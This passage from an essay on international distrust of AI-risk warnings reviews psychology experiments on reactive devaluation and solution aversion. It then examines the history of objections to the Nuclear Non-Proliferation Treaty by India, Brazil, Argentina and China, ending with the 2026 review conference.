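The last test, willingness to make sacrifices, applies to both sides. A leader can show that its fear is real by giving up part of its lead. A follower can show that it really thinks the warnings are a trick by turning down money or market access that comes with safety conditions. This test favours rich countries, because a poor country may need the money enough to accept conditions it thinks are pointless. Its acceptance is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't believe the warnings are a trick. A refusal can also mislead if the government gains popularity at home by defying a powerful foreign country. That gain may outweigh the lost money, just as a company can benefit overall from a safety rule that costs its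 competitors more.

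## Experiments and surveys on distrust of a rival's message

Psychologists and economists have measured how people respond to messages from rivals and from advisers who gain by being believed. Hardly any of these experiments concern AI, but their participants, like countries behind in AI, have to judge a plan or a danger partly by who is describing it.

### The same proposal under different names

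During the Cold War, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues stopped pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked them about a nuclear disarmament plan. Both superpowers would halve their long-range weapons immediately and make further cuts over about fifteen years. The researchers told some pedestrians that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, others that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and the rest that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Among those told it was Reagan's, 90 per cent thought the plan was even-handed or favoured the United States. The figure was 80 per cent for the analysts and 44 per cent for Gorbachev.

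Ross called this reactive devaluation, meaning that people think less of an offer because an adversary has made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) also discusses Stanford students who wanted their university to sell its shares in companies operating in apartheid South Africa. The students compared two compromises, an immediate sale of the shares in certain companies and a sale of all such shares if apartheid had not ended by a deadline. When students heard that the university was about to adopt the deadline plan, 85 per cent thought the immediate sale was the bigger concession. When they heard that it was about to adopt the immediate sale, only 40 per cent thought so. The figure was 69 per cent when neither plan was imminent.

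This result makes it harder to judge a government's sincerity by how it responds to an offer. The students thought less of whichever plan was on offer, even though they were only filling in a questionnaire, not bargaining. If a lagging state asks for computing power and then finds fault with an offer of it, its new objections look like a bargaining tactic, but the government could be raising them in good faith, out of motivated belief.

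Some devaluation of a rival's proposal is reasonable. Few pedestrians could work out whom a missile treaty would favour, so knowing who proposed it gave them useful evidence. If one side's gain is the other's loss, a rival's support for a plan is evidence against it. That reasoning applies well to chip export controls, but much less to a joint limit on a danger that threatens both countries. The street survey cannot show how much of the 36-point gap between the analysts and Gorbachev came from sound inference and how much from dislike.

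*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same effect in a live conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan by their own government lower if they thought the Palestinians had written it. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers credited it to the other side. Arabs and Jewish "hawks" also thought that a proposal from Israel's dovish government was bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, which means the hawks distrusted their own government. Jewish "doves" did not share this view of the proposal.

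A third study by Maoz and colleagues looked at whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on who wrote it. Proposals to limit AI are easy to read in different ways. A phrase such as "the most capable models" could cover only American systems or Chinese ones too, and a suspicious reader will assume the worse meaning. Exact definitions might therefore reduce some of the distrust, though not the part that comes from dislike of the author.

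Americans who merely sympathise with one side also show the effect. *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* reproduces a passage in which pro-Israeli Americans thought a hypothetical peace proposal favoured the Palestinians when they believed Palestinians had written it. The other side's response can also change people's opinion of a plan. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read a news report about an Israeli concession, and their rating of the concession depended partly on whether the report said the other side had accepted or rejected it. Trump invited Americans to judge a policy by a rival's reaction when he complained that only China was happy about restraint on AI.

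Later work has also found reactive devaluation. Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested it in one of three large experiments on group decisions. Some participants decided alone, some discussed the matter as equals in an online chatroom, and some advised a leader who made the final choice. Groups were just as prone to the bias as individuals, and neither group structure reduced it significantly. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones.

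In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments with participants simulated by giving the language model GPT-4o real people's survey profiles. In five of six group comparisons, the simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones. The simulation is useful for choosing which experiments to run next, but it is not another replication because no people took part.

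### Harm that looks deliberate

The ladder-kicking accusation concerns motives, and people are quick to see a harmful side effect as intentional. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and saying he doesn't care. Of those asked, 82 per cent said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would instead help the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent, only 23 per cent said that he helped it intentionally.

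An American official who supports a safety rule knowing it will hold back poorer countries is in much the same position as the chairman. Many people in those countries will conclude that the rule was meant to hold them back. Even if they are wrong, they may have a fair complaint, because a government that foresees harm to others and ignores it deserves some blame. That complaint supports the unfair-remedy claim but gives little support to the disbelief claim.

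People also judge their own side's motives more kindly than a rival's. In *Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict* (2014), the psychologists Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges studied 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Each group tended to say that love of its own people motivated its side and hatred motivated the other. The bias shrank when the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party accurately. Some of them must have been able to give a fairer answer without the money, but they may have been exaggerating for effect or not thinking hard.

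This bias seems to be stronger in people who feel threatened. In two studies in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, people who felt more threatened by a rival group rated its motives as worse, but did not rate their own group's motives differently. The researchers measured how threatened people felt but did not manipulate it, so distrust may have caused the sense of threat. If threat does cause distrust, each advance by American AI companies would make Beijing less likely to believe their warnings, even though it would also make the danger more plausible.

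### When the remedy affects belief in the danger

In *Solution Aversion*, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) asked whether people deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Their samples were small, between 120 and 188 people in the main experiments. In one of these, Americans read a scientific statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. Some also read about solutions based on emissions taxes or regulation, and others about free-market solutions, such as green technology that American companies could sell. Among Republicans, 22 per cent of those who read about the regulatory solutions believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about the market solutions. The type of solution made no difference to Democrats' answers.

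Democrats can react this way too. In another experiment, Campbell and Kay asked about violent home break-ins, with looser gun laws as the solution. People who favoured gun control tended to play down how often such break-ins happen.

*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Dan Kahan and colleagues, 2015) supports the climate result and extends it beyond the United States, with a larger sample of about 3,000 people in the United States and England. Some read about stricter limits on emissions and others about geoengineering, technology to counteract warming directly, before they judged the same climate study. Opposing cultural groups disagreed less about the study's validity if they had first read about geoengineering.

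These findings suggest that people will doubt AI warnings more when the warnings come with export controls. An official in a restricted country is told that AI could escape human control and that the country therefore may not buy the best chips. Accepting the warning makes the restriction harder to oppose, so the official has a motive to examine the evidence of danger more sceptically than if it came from a scientist who proposed joint inspections or shared computing power. Chinese listeners hear this combination from Amodei, who asks for both limits on AI and chip controls on China.

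If solution aversion is at work, belief in the danger should vary with how much a country would lose from the remedy, even among officials who have seen the same evidence. Belief should also rise when someone proposes a fairer remedy, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. People who gain from the remedy may have the opposite bias. An American who already wants to contain China has a reason to accept frightening claims about AI too easily, because they make containment seem like a safety measure.

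Suspicion of the source could produce some of the same results. A reader who sees a climate forecast next to a case for carbon taxes might infer that whoever paired them wants the taxes, and therefore discount the forecast. A lagging state could likewise discount a warning that comes with export controls, without any wishful thinking. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the source fixed and make clear that someone else had chosen the remedy.

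Mediators have seen similar resistance outside the laboratory. Bland and Ross (2008), in *Relational Barriers*, concluded from their work in Northern Ireland and with Israelis and Palestinians that people stay closed to arguments that would expose them to intolerable uncertainty, threat or humiliation. They also concluded that it is futile to explain why one's own side is right without addressing the other side's fears about the future. Weaker parties, they found, tend to respond coolly to a stronger party's concessions, even when they would benefit from them.

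Bland and Ross's account of ceasefires closely fits a pause in AI development. The stronger side thinks it has given up the chance to dictate terms, while the weaker side feels humiliated and fears that the ceasefire will leave it permanently behind, so each believes it has sacrificed more. Bland and Ross advise describing a future that the other side would find bearable, as Nelson Mandela did when he spoke of the place of white South Africans under majority rule, without making any concession on majority rule itself. Americans proposing a pause could likewise say what followers would be free to build afterwards, without first conceding that the warnings were exaggerated.

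### How far people trust a biased speaker

In experiments on cheap talk, by contrast, people often believe a self-interested speaker more than theory predicts. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006) turned Crawford and Sobel's model into a game for paid subjects. A sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose an action. As in the model, the sender wanted the action to exceed the true number by a set amount that both players knew.

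As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the sender's bias grew. But senders revealed more of the truth, and receivers relied on the messages more, than they would in equilibrium. Messages carried some information even when the bias was so large that they should have carried none.

Cai and Wang explain this by how many steps ahead people think. Suppose the number is 5 and the sender wants the receiver to go 2 higher. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender who expects to be believed says 7. A receiver who expects that exaggeration subtracts 2 and gets back to 5. A sender who expects the subtraction says 9, and that receiver ends up at 7. Most people stop after a step or two, so messages still carry information about the true number, and a receiver who ignores them loses money. How much the receiver should subtract depends on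 how many steps ahead the sender thinks, which the receiver has to guess.

Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, tracked senders' eye movements and pupil size in a similar game. Senders again revealed too much. The researchers calculated that receivers could have earned 16 to 21 per cent more by using the eye data together with the messages. Governments judging an AI company's warnings might also gain from evidence that the company doesn't choose to send, such as its internal test results or what its staff tell one another.

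People also lie less when the lie would hurt someone badly. In *Deception*, Uri Gneezy (2005) paired 450 students and had one in each pair, the sender, tell the other, the receiver, which of two options would pay the receiver more. When lying gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36 per cent of senders lied. Only 17 per cent lied when the same $1 gain would cost the receiver $10, but 52 per cent did when the sender also stood to gain $10. Receivers followed the advice 78 per cent of the time, although they did not know what the sender would earn. AI leaders might gain a lot from lying to followers, who could lose a lot, so this evidence leaves the leaders' honesty uncertain.

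These subjects trusted too much, while the people in Ross's studies may have trusted too little, probably because a sender in a laboratory game is an anonymous fellow student with a known incentive, whereas Gorbachev led an enemy state. If so, China is more likely than a friendly country to dismiss American warnings too quickly. A country on good terms with the United States might instead too readily accept the American view of both the danger and the remedy.

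Groups may bluff differently from individuals. *Crisis Bargaining with Collective Decision Making* reports experiments in which groups played bluffing games with varying payoffs, group sizes and voting rules. Their behaviour did not fit the standard equilibrium but broadly fitted a theory in which group members vote on what to do and the voting rule affects how much the group bluffs. The credibility of a government's warning may therefore depend on how that government makes decisions as well as on what it wants.

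### Admitting an interest

Leaders may not allay suspicion by admitting what they stand to gain. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), found that such disclosure can backfire. Subjects looked briefly at a jar of coins from a distance, then guessed its value with advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. In some cases, subjects knew that their adviser earned more if they guessed too high.

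Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their interest was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Disclosure seems to have made them feel free to exaggerate, perhaps because they expected listeners to discount their advice or thought the listeners had been fairly warned. Listeners did discount the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than when the interest was secret.

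Other experiments have not always found this harm. One example is *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013), by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters. Together, the two experiments suggest that admitting an interest does not reliably protect the listener, even when it does no damage.

Most governments already know that AI companies have a commercial interest, so a formal disclosure would add little. But they lack a way to work out how much to discount the companies' warnings because of it. In the coin experiment, a closer look at the jar would have solved this problem. The equivalent for AI is to let a lagging state's own researchers test the models.

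### What publics and officials think of the warnings

No published survey appears to have asked the public, officials or AI researchers in lagging states what motive they see behind warnings of AI catastrophe. Some Chinese commentators and internet users have said the warnings are meant to keep China behind, but their remarks don't show how many people believe this. The closest evidence is about US-China relations in general.

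Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022), in *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, ran parallel survey experiments in both countries. They attribute the tensions over trade partly to citizens' growing concern that the two sides gain unequally. A similar concern could lead people to oppose a joint limit on AI, even one they thought would make their own country safer, if they feared it would also make the other country stronger. Researchers who asked only whether people supported the limit could mistake this objection for disbelief in the danger.

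Research on officials' private views is rarer, and the best example comes from the United States, the leading country. Cerny and Truex (2024) conducted more than 50 interviews and a survey experiment with nearly 500 American foreign-policy and national-security professionals. Opinions about China varied noticeably, but about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure to sound more hawkish, and many feared that others would think them naive or compromised. Some of Washington's public hostility to China may therefore be posturing aimed at colleagues rather than at Beijing, and a Chinese official cannot easily tell which statements are sincere.

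The same method would work in Beijing, New Delhi or Nairobi if officials could answer anonymously. Researchers could show every respondent the same warning but vary whether it came from an American company, a Chinese one or the respondent's own national academy. Separately, they could vary whether the remedy was export controls, equal limits or shared computing power. They would then ask how likely the danger was and whether the remedy was fair. If belief in the danger changed with the source, that would point to distrust of the speaker; if it changed with the remedy, that would point to solution aversion. A respondent who accepted the danger in every version but rejected export controls would be making the unfair-remedy claim.

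### From individuals to governments

Most subjects in these experiments were Americans, and many were students, but the results may still apply elsewhere. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers who repeated four prominent international relations experiments in a deliberately varied set of countries, including India, Brazil and Nigeria, found effects in consistent directions. None of the four tested reactive devaluation, however, so it would still be worth studying attitudes to American AI proposals in those countries.

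Officials also seem to differ from the public less than one might expect. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2021) compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how much the two groups differ. Experience can even strengthen a reaction. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues had 102 policy and business elites play a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The elites, who had an average of 21 years' experience, refused low offers more often than students or the general public did. A lagging state's negotiators might therefore reject an unfair AI agreement that would leave their country safer, and not just as a bargaining tactic.

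Giving officials more evidence may not reduce their distrust. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard et al., 2019) tested 954 Danish politicians and found that their existing attitudes distorted how they read information about public services, and that the distortion grew when they received more evidence. Costly signals can fail for a similar reason. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) ran two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and found that such signals did most to reassure the people who needed reassurance least. Similarly, a unilateral American pause could persuade the Chinese officials who already took the danger seriously but leave the rest suspicious.

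A survey respondent, however, answers within minutes, usually after reading a few paragraphs, and loses nothing by being wrong. A government can consult its own scientists, compare what American companies tell the public with what its intelligence services learn about them, and check whether earlier warnings came true. Careers and budgets within the government also depend on the answer, which the experiments leave out. The group studies reproduce only some of these conditions. Zhu and colleagues cite one in which groups at first judged an adversary more resolved than individuals did, then changed their minds less when new information arrived. Those groups were temporary and had no files, laboratories or spies, so the study cannot show whether a ministry would use such resources to correct its first impression or to defend it.

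## The nuclear record: objections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty was an earlier quarrel of the same kind as the one over AI. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union warned that nuclear war would become more likely as more countries acquired nuclear weapons, and they drafted a treaty that would stop the spread but let them keep their own. India, Brazil and China accused them of protecting their lead. Some of the critics' secret papers are now open, so historians can compare what officials said in public with what they wrote to one another and what their countries later did.

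### The treaty's terms

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its preamble warns that a nuclear war would devastate "all mankind" and that the spread of nuclear weapons would make such a war more likely (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Four articles set out the treaty's bargain.

- Article I: states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them to anyone, and not to help states without them to get them.
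- Article II: states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or receive them.
- Article IV: every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that can must help others to develop it.
- Article VI: every party promises to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

A state without nuclear weapons that builds one has plainly broken Article II, but Article VI sets no deadline or numerical target for disarmament, so a nuclear state can claim for decades to be complying. Inspection is also unequal, because Article III requires only the states without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear material.

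Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, China by a little over two years. A country that tested later could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. Article VIII also allows any of the five to block an amendment that would change the date.

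The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, so the states without weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

### What the critics said in public

In September 1967, V.C. Trivedi, India's delegate to the disarmament talks in Geneva, set out his country's case against the superpowers' draft treaty. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967), he called nuclear bombs "weapons of terror and destruction" and said that the non-aligned countries wished to remain without them. He complained that the draft offered no balance between "a platitude" and "a prohibition", because it forbade countries without nuclear weapons to build them while letting nuclear states build more. He also pointed out that Article I stopped nuclear states from helping other countries get the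 bomb but not from helping one another.

In the 1950s, British and French diplomats made the same argument, that more countries would build bombs unless the existing powers stopped producing them. By 1967 both countries had arsenals, and Trivedi told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that "they are not saying it now". He also denied that India was asking for compensation.

The word "apartheid" entered the dispute at about this time. The United States wanted to ban all nuclear explosive devices in states without nuclear weapons and to sell those states nuclear explosions for civil engineering instead. *NPT@50*, an archival study from IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, reports that India called this proposal "atomic apartheid".

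Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, made the phrase "nuclear apartheid" famous thirty years later in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), published after India tested five nuclear devices that May. He described a club of countries from Vancouver to Vladivostok that had nuclear protection, while Africa and southern Asia had none. If deterrence worked in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He said India would accept either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone.

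As Brazil's foreign minister in 1963, João Augusto de Araújo Castro gave a speech on disarmament, development and decolonisation that Vargas, in *Um mundo que também é nosso*, calls the best known in Brazilian diplomatic history. By the early 1970s he was objecting to the treaty as part of an attempt by the great powers to freeze the distribution of world power. He argued that the UN Charter had given the victors of 1945 permanent seats on the Security Council, and that the treaty now gave a permanent privilege to the countries that had the bomb in January 1967. He also objected to its premise that armed countries were mature enough to trust and unarmed ones were the danger.

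China came closest to denying that nuclear weapons were dangerous. Mao Zedong had called the atom bomb a paper tiger in 1946, and his government repeated the phrase when it announced its first test in October 1964. But in the same announcement it proposed a world summit to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons, which would have been pointless if they were harmless. It also called the 1963 treaty against atmospheric tests a fraud designed to protect a monopoly. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty appeared, Chinese newspapers called it another fraud by Washington and Moscow.

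None of these critics seriously denied that nuclear weapons could kill millions, but some rejected the preamble's other warning, that the danger grows as more countries get them. China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, said in 1965 that it would be better if more countries had the bomb, and Singh's question about deterrence implies something similar. A government can therefore accept that a technology is dangerous and still disbelieve the claim used to justify restricting it.

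A country could consider the treaty unequal and still support it. A Swedish delegate told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the successor to the Geneva committee, that the treaty was discriminatory by nature but that the whole world should support it anyway. Sweden had seriously considered building its own bomb, so it had given up that option.

### What Indian officials wrote to one another

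Two months before the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty, Ambassador M.A. Husain assessed India's own arguments in *NPT and Security Assurances* (1968), a top-secret paper for Prime Minister Indira Gandhi. According to IDSA, Husain had spoken of atomic apartheid in Geneva.

In private he thought several of the public objections were weak. He wrote that India's complaint that the existing powers could go on building weapons was "purely tactical", and he found it unconvincing because the treaty was openly about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. He called India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions "scientifically untenable". He thought inspecting American and British power stations would achieve little, since either government could hide anything in its weapons programme. He had more sympathy with the demand for a link to disarmament, and thought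 it fair to press the nuclear powers for early steps.

Husain also advised Gandhi not to make too much of the threat from China. If the Chinese bomb looked like India's main reason for refusing the treaty, the nuclear powers might remove that reason by offering better guarantees. Emphasizing the threat would also encourage Indians who wanted a bomb.

A committee of senior officials then decided how India would respond to proposed improvements to the treaty. Husain (1968), in *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brief Answers*, records that India was to vote for any popular amendment on disarmament, then explain that it did "not go far enough". The prime minister's secretary, P.N. Haksar (1968), in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, passed this on to the delegation and added that it was "safe to predict" that no amendment would go far enough. This was posture,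 because the officials had decided to refuse the amended treaty before they knew what the amendments would be.

IDSA concludes that India used idealism to disguise its national interest. The voting instructions fit that conclusion, but Haksar repeated the moral case in a private paper. He thought the superpowers' stockpiles were the real danger and that signing the treaty would create a false impression of progress, and he wrote that Indian nuclear weapons were "neither necessary nor desirable". He estimated the two stockpiles at 320,000 megatons, compared with 6 megatons for all of the Second World War. American figures declassified later put the United States' peak at about 20,500 megatons, so Haksar greatly overestimated the danger.

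His paper is imperfect evidence of what he believed. IDSA notes that the text was meant for the cabinet, and that Haksar added the opening paragraphs to keep the policy consistent with India's earlier statements. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* describes another Haksar note, perhaps from the same year, as the most important document on how India's nuclear weapons policy evolved. The declassified papers show that Indian strategists were uneasy about China's repeated tests.

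U.S. Embassy New Delhi's *NPT Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence* (1968) reports that Gandhi told the Canadians, who were trying to persuade her to sign, that the treaty was no step towards peace, that India would gain nothing from it, and that the guarantees on offer were not credible. India had sent an envoy to Moscow, Washington and London in 1967 to ask for firmer guarantees, but did not get them. That makes Husain's wish to avoid new offers look less cynical, since a slightly better guarantee might have been hard to refuse and still useless in a war.

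The independent-expert test is inconclusive for India because two successive heads of its atomic programme disagreed about whether to build a bomb, though neither thought nuclear weapons were a hoax. Homi Bhabha, who founded the programme, said after China's nuclear test that a bomb would be cheap and would deter an attack. His successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed building one.

Husain's assessment also supports the accusers on one point, that the leading nuclear powers wanted to preserve their advantage. American and Soviet officials had told India privately that the United States and the Soviet Union must keep their lead over China while China went on developing weapons. This motive did not make hydrogen bombs any less dangerous. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, had its own reasons to want that lead to last.

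### India after it caught up

India suffered for refusing to sign the treaty. After it exploded a device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, Canada ended nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. India was largely shut out of nuclear trade for more than thirty years. If its objections had been only a bargaining position, it would probably have settled sooner.

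It is less clear what India hoped to gain by refusing to sign the treaty. Officials called the 1974 explosion peaceful, although Husain had told the prime minister six years earlier that nobody could tell such a device from a bomb. But India then waited 24 years before testing again. The member of parliament M.R. Masani had complained in the Lok Sabha (1968) that a policy of neither signing the treaty nor building the bomb gave India the worst of both worlds, and India stayed in roughly that position for a long time.

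Trivedi had said that the non-aligned countries did not believe in nuclear weapons, but by 1998 Singh was calling such weapons a currency of power that India could not do without. Singh admitted the change, saying that India had moved from being "totally moralistic" to "a little more realistic". He could now point to China's help for Pakistan's weapons programme and to the 1995 extension of the treaty, which had made the five powers' status permanent.

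Indian and other South Asian critics found these reasons unconvincing. An article in Himal, a South Asian magazine, argued that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier, and that India's own doctrine had called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests partly to Indian leaders' belief that the weapons were essential to security, and partly to a public desire for international recognition. Pakistan tested its own weapons within three weeks, so even if India gained status, it now faced an openly nuclear neighbour.

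In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception that let India buy reactors and fuel without signing the treaty, provided that it kept its promise not to test nuclear weapons and let inspectors into its civilian plants. India accepted, and went on producing material for weapons. The deal ended India's exclusion from peaceful nuclear trade, which had been one of its complaints, and India's tone softened. By 2017 its delegate, Amandeep Gill, was telling the UN that India "abides by the principles and objectives of the NPT", as Business Standard reported, but India still would not join. *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee* (2024), published by India's Permanent Mission to the UN, objects that calls for India to join conflict with the principle that a treaty binds only states that freely consent.

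In 2017, 122 countries at the UN voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, which was much closer to India's old demand. India stayed away from the talks, as did every other nuclear-armed state. It could fairly say that signing would have meant disarming alone. But Trivedi had asked for equal rules, and by the time they were offered, India had an arsenal to lose. Motivated belief seems to explain this record better than posture alone does. India's resentment was real and it made sacrifices to act on it, but its view of what remedy was just changed as its own position improved.

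### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil's private record resembles India's. In October 1967 President Artur da Costa e Silva told his National Security Council that Brazil might make devices that could explode, but would not call them bombs. From the late 1970s the Brazilian armed forces ran a secret uranium enrichment programme, and Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant. The governments that complained loudest that the treaty froze the distribution of power were also keeping open a way to gain more power themselves.

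Brazil and Argentina's later conduct is harder to explain as posture. In the 1980s, as both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites. In 1990 Brazil's president publicly closed a shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test. The following year the two governments set up a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, and they also let in the IAEA. Both had called the treaty's inspections discriminatory, but each accepted inspections that applied equally to its main rival. This is consistent with a sincere belief that the treaty's remedy was unfair.

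Argentina joined the unequal treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, though its text had not changed. Brazil's official account, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), cites the end of the Cold War and the stronger treaty reviews agreed in 1995. By the time Brazil joined, Argentina, its only plausible nuclear rival, had also opened its plants to Brazilian inspectors, so joining meant giving up less than it would have in 1968. Carnegie Endowment (2015) describes Brazil's wish for the moral high ground as sometimes conflicting with its immediate interests, and gives as one example its reluctance to sign the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which allows more intrusive inspections.

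### China and France join the club

France did not sign the treaty in 1968 but told the UN that it would behave as if it had. France and China both joined in 1992 as recognised nuclear powers.

Catching up doesn't easily explain when China accepted the treaty, even though China looks like the clearest case of a country changing its view after it caught up. The treaty had offered China a privileged place from the start, and narrow self-interest would have led it to sign much earlier, but it refused for 24 years. Under Mao, China was hostile to both superpowers and wanted to lead the countries they excluded. It changed its position only after it had opened its economy and no longer gained much from that role.

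After China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it defended the rules it had denounced. Singh complained that in 1996 China insisted on a clause that made the treaty banning all nuclear tests depend on India's signature. He said China was supplying nuclear technology to Pakistan at the same time. Singh was not a neutral witness, but the test-ban treaty does contain the clause he described.

China also still makes the accusation, now as a nuclear power with a much smaller arsenal than America's. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that China's delegate, Sun Xiaobo, told the treaty's review conference that "one certain country" exaggerated nuclear threats as a pretext for modernising its own forces. He rejected an American proposal for arms control talks among several powers as an attempt to shift responsibility onto others. China thus defends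 the treaty's distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which benefits it, but objects to equal treatment among the five recognised nuclear powers, which might put it at a disadvantage.

### Whether the critics were right

The critics predicted that the nuclear powers would keep their weapons, and they have. The world's stockpile fell from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly because Washington and Moscow made cuts after the Cold War. But none of the five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty has come close to disarming, and the last agreement limiting American and Russian forces expired in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* notes that the two countries have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

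In 2013 the political scientists Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka extended the charge to the experts. They described a "nonproliferation complex" of government offices, think tanks, campaign groups and university programmes that depends on the nuclear powers for money and access. They argued that its members worry about countries that might get the bomb and neglect the thousands of warheads that already exist, which makes the existing arsenals seem normal. Critics of AI safety research make a similar complaint about its ties to AI companies. Such ties might explain why a field studies some dangers more than others, but they don't show whether those dangers are real. The nonproliferation field is also less deferential than the charge implies, since the Arms Control Association, a Washington group within it, is among the five powers' harshest critics.

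The main defence of the treaty is that countries without weapons gained too, because Article II protects them from one another. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them now. Argentina is safer because Brazil has no bomb, whatever the Americans do. But the gain was uneven. A country with no nuclear neighbour and no prospect of building a bomb gave up little, whereas India could have built its own and had a hostile neighbour that the treaty allowed to keep its weapons. The Swedish and Indian views of the treaty could therefore both be reasonable.

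If states reject non-proliferation rules because they find them unfair, disarmament by the nuclear-armed states ought to make them more cooperative. Sceptics reply that governments decide whether to seek the bomb based on what their neighbours do. In a 2012 article, the American political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined several ways disarmament could affect other states' cooperation. It might strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons, fulfil the nuclear-armed states' side of a bargain, or take an argument away from pro-bomb politicians elsewhere. It might also alarm allies who rely on American protection and push them to seek their own weapons. Knopf judged that the overall effect would probably be helpful but modest, and would vary from country to country.

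The cases here fit that judgement. American and Russian arsenals were shrinking fast in the 1990s when India and Pakistan tested, and North Korea tested in 2006. The leaders' conduct seems to have more effect on how willingly the other members support stricter rules. In *What does not exist cannot proliferate* (Amorim, Aboul Gheit and colleagues, 2005), the foreign ministers of seven non-nuclear countries reminded the nuclear powers that giving up the bomb had been half of a bargain. All seven countries stayed in the treaty.

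### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026, after four weeks in New York, they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that negotiators had removed a condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on improving future reviews.

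Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear powers working together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the draft, even as they accused one another of bad faith. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the provisions that were removed or weakened, including the call for urgent disarmament and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. These changes fit the pattern Araújo Castro described. Negotiators also dropped a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons.

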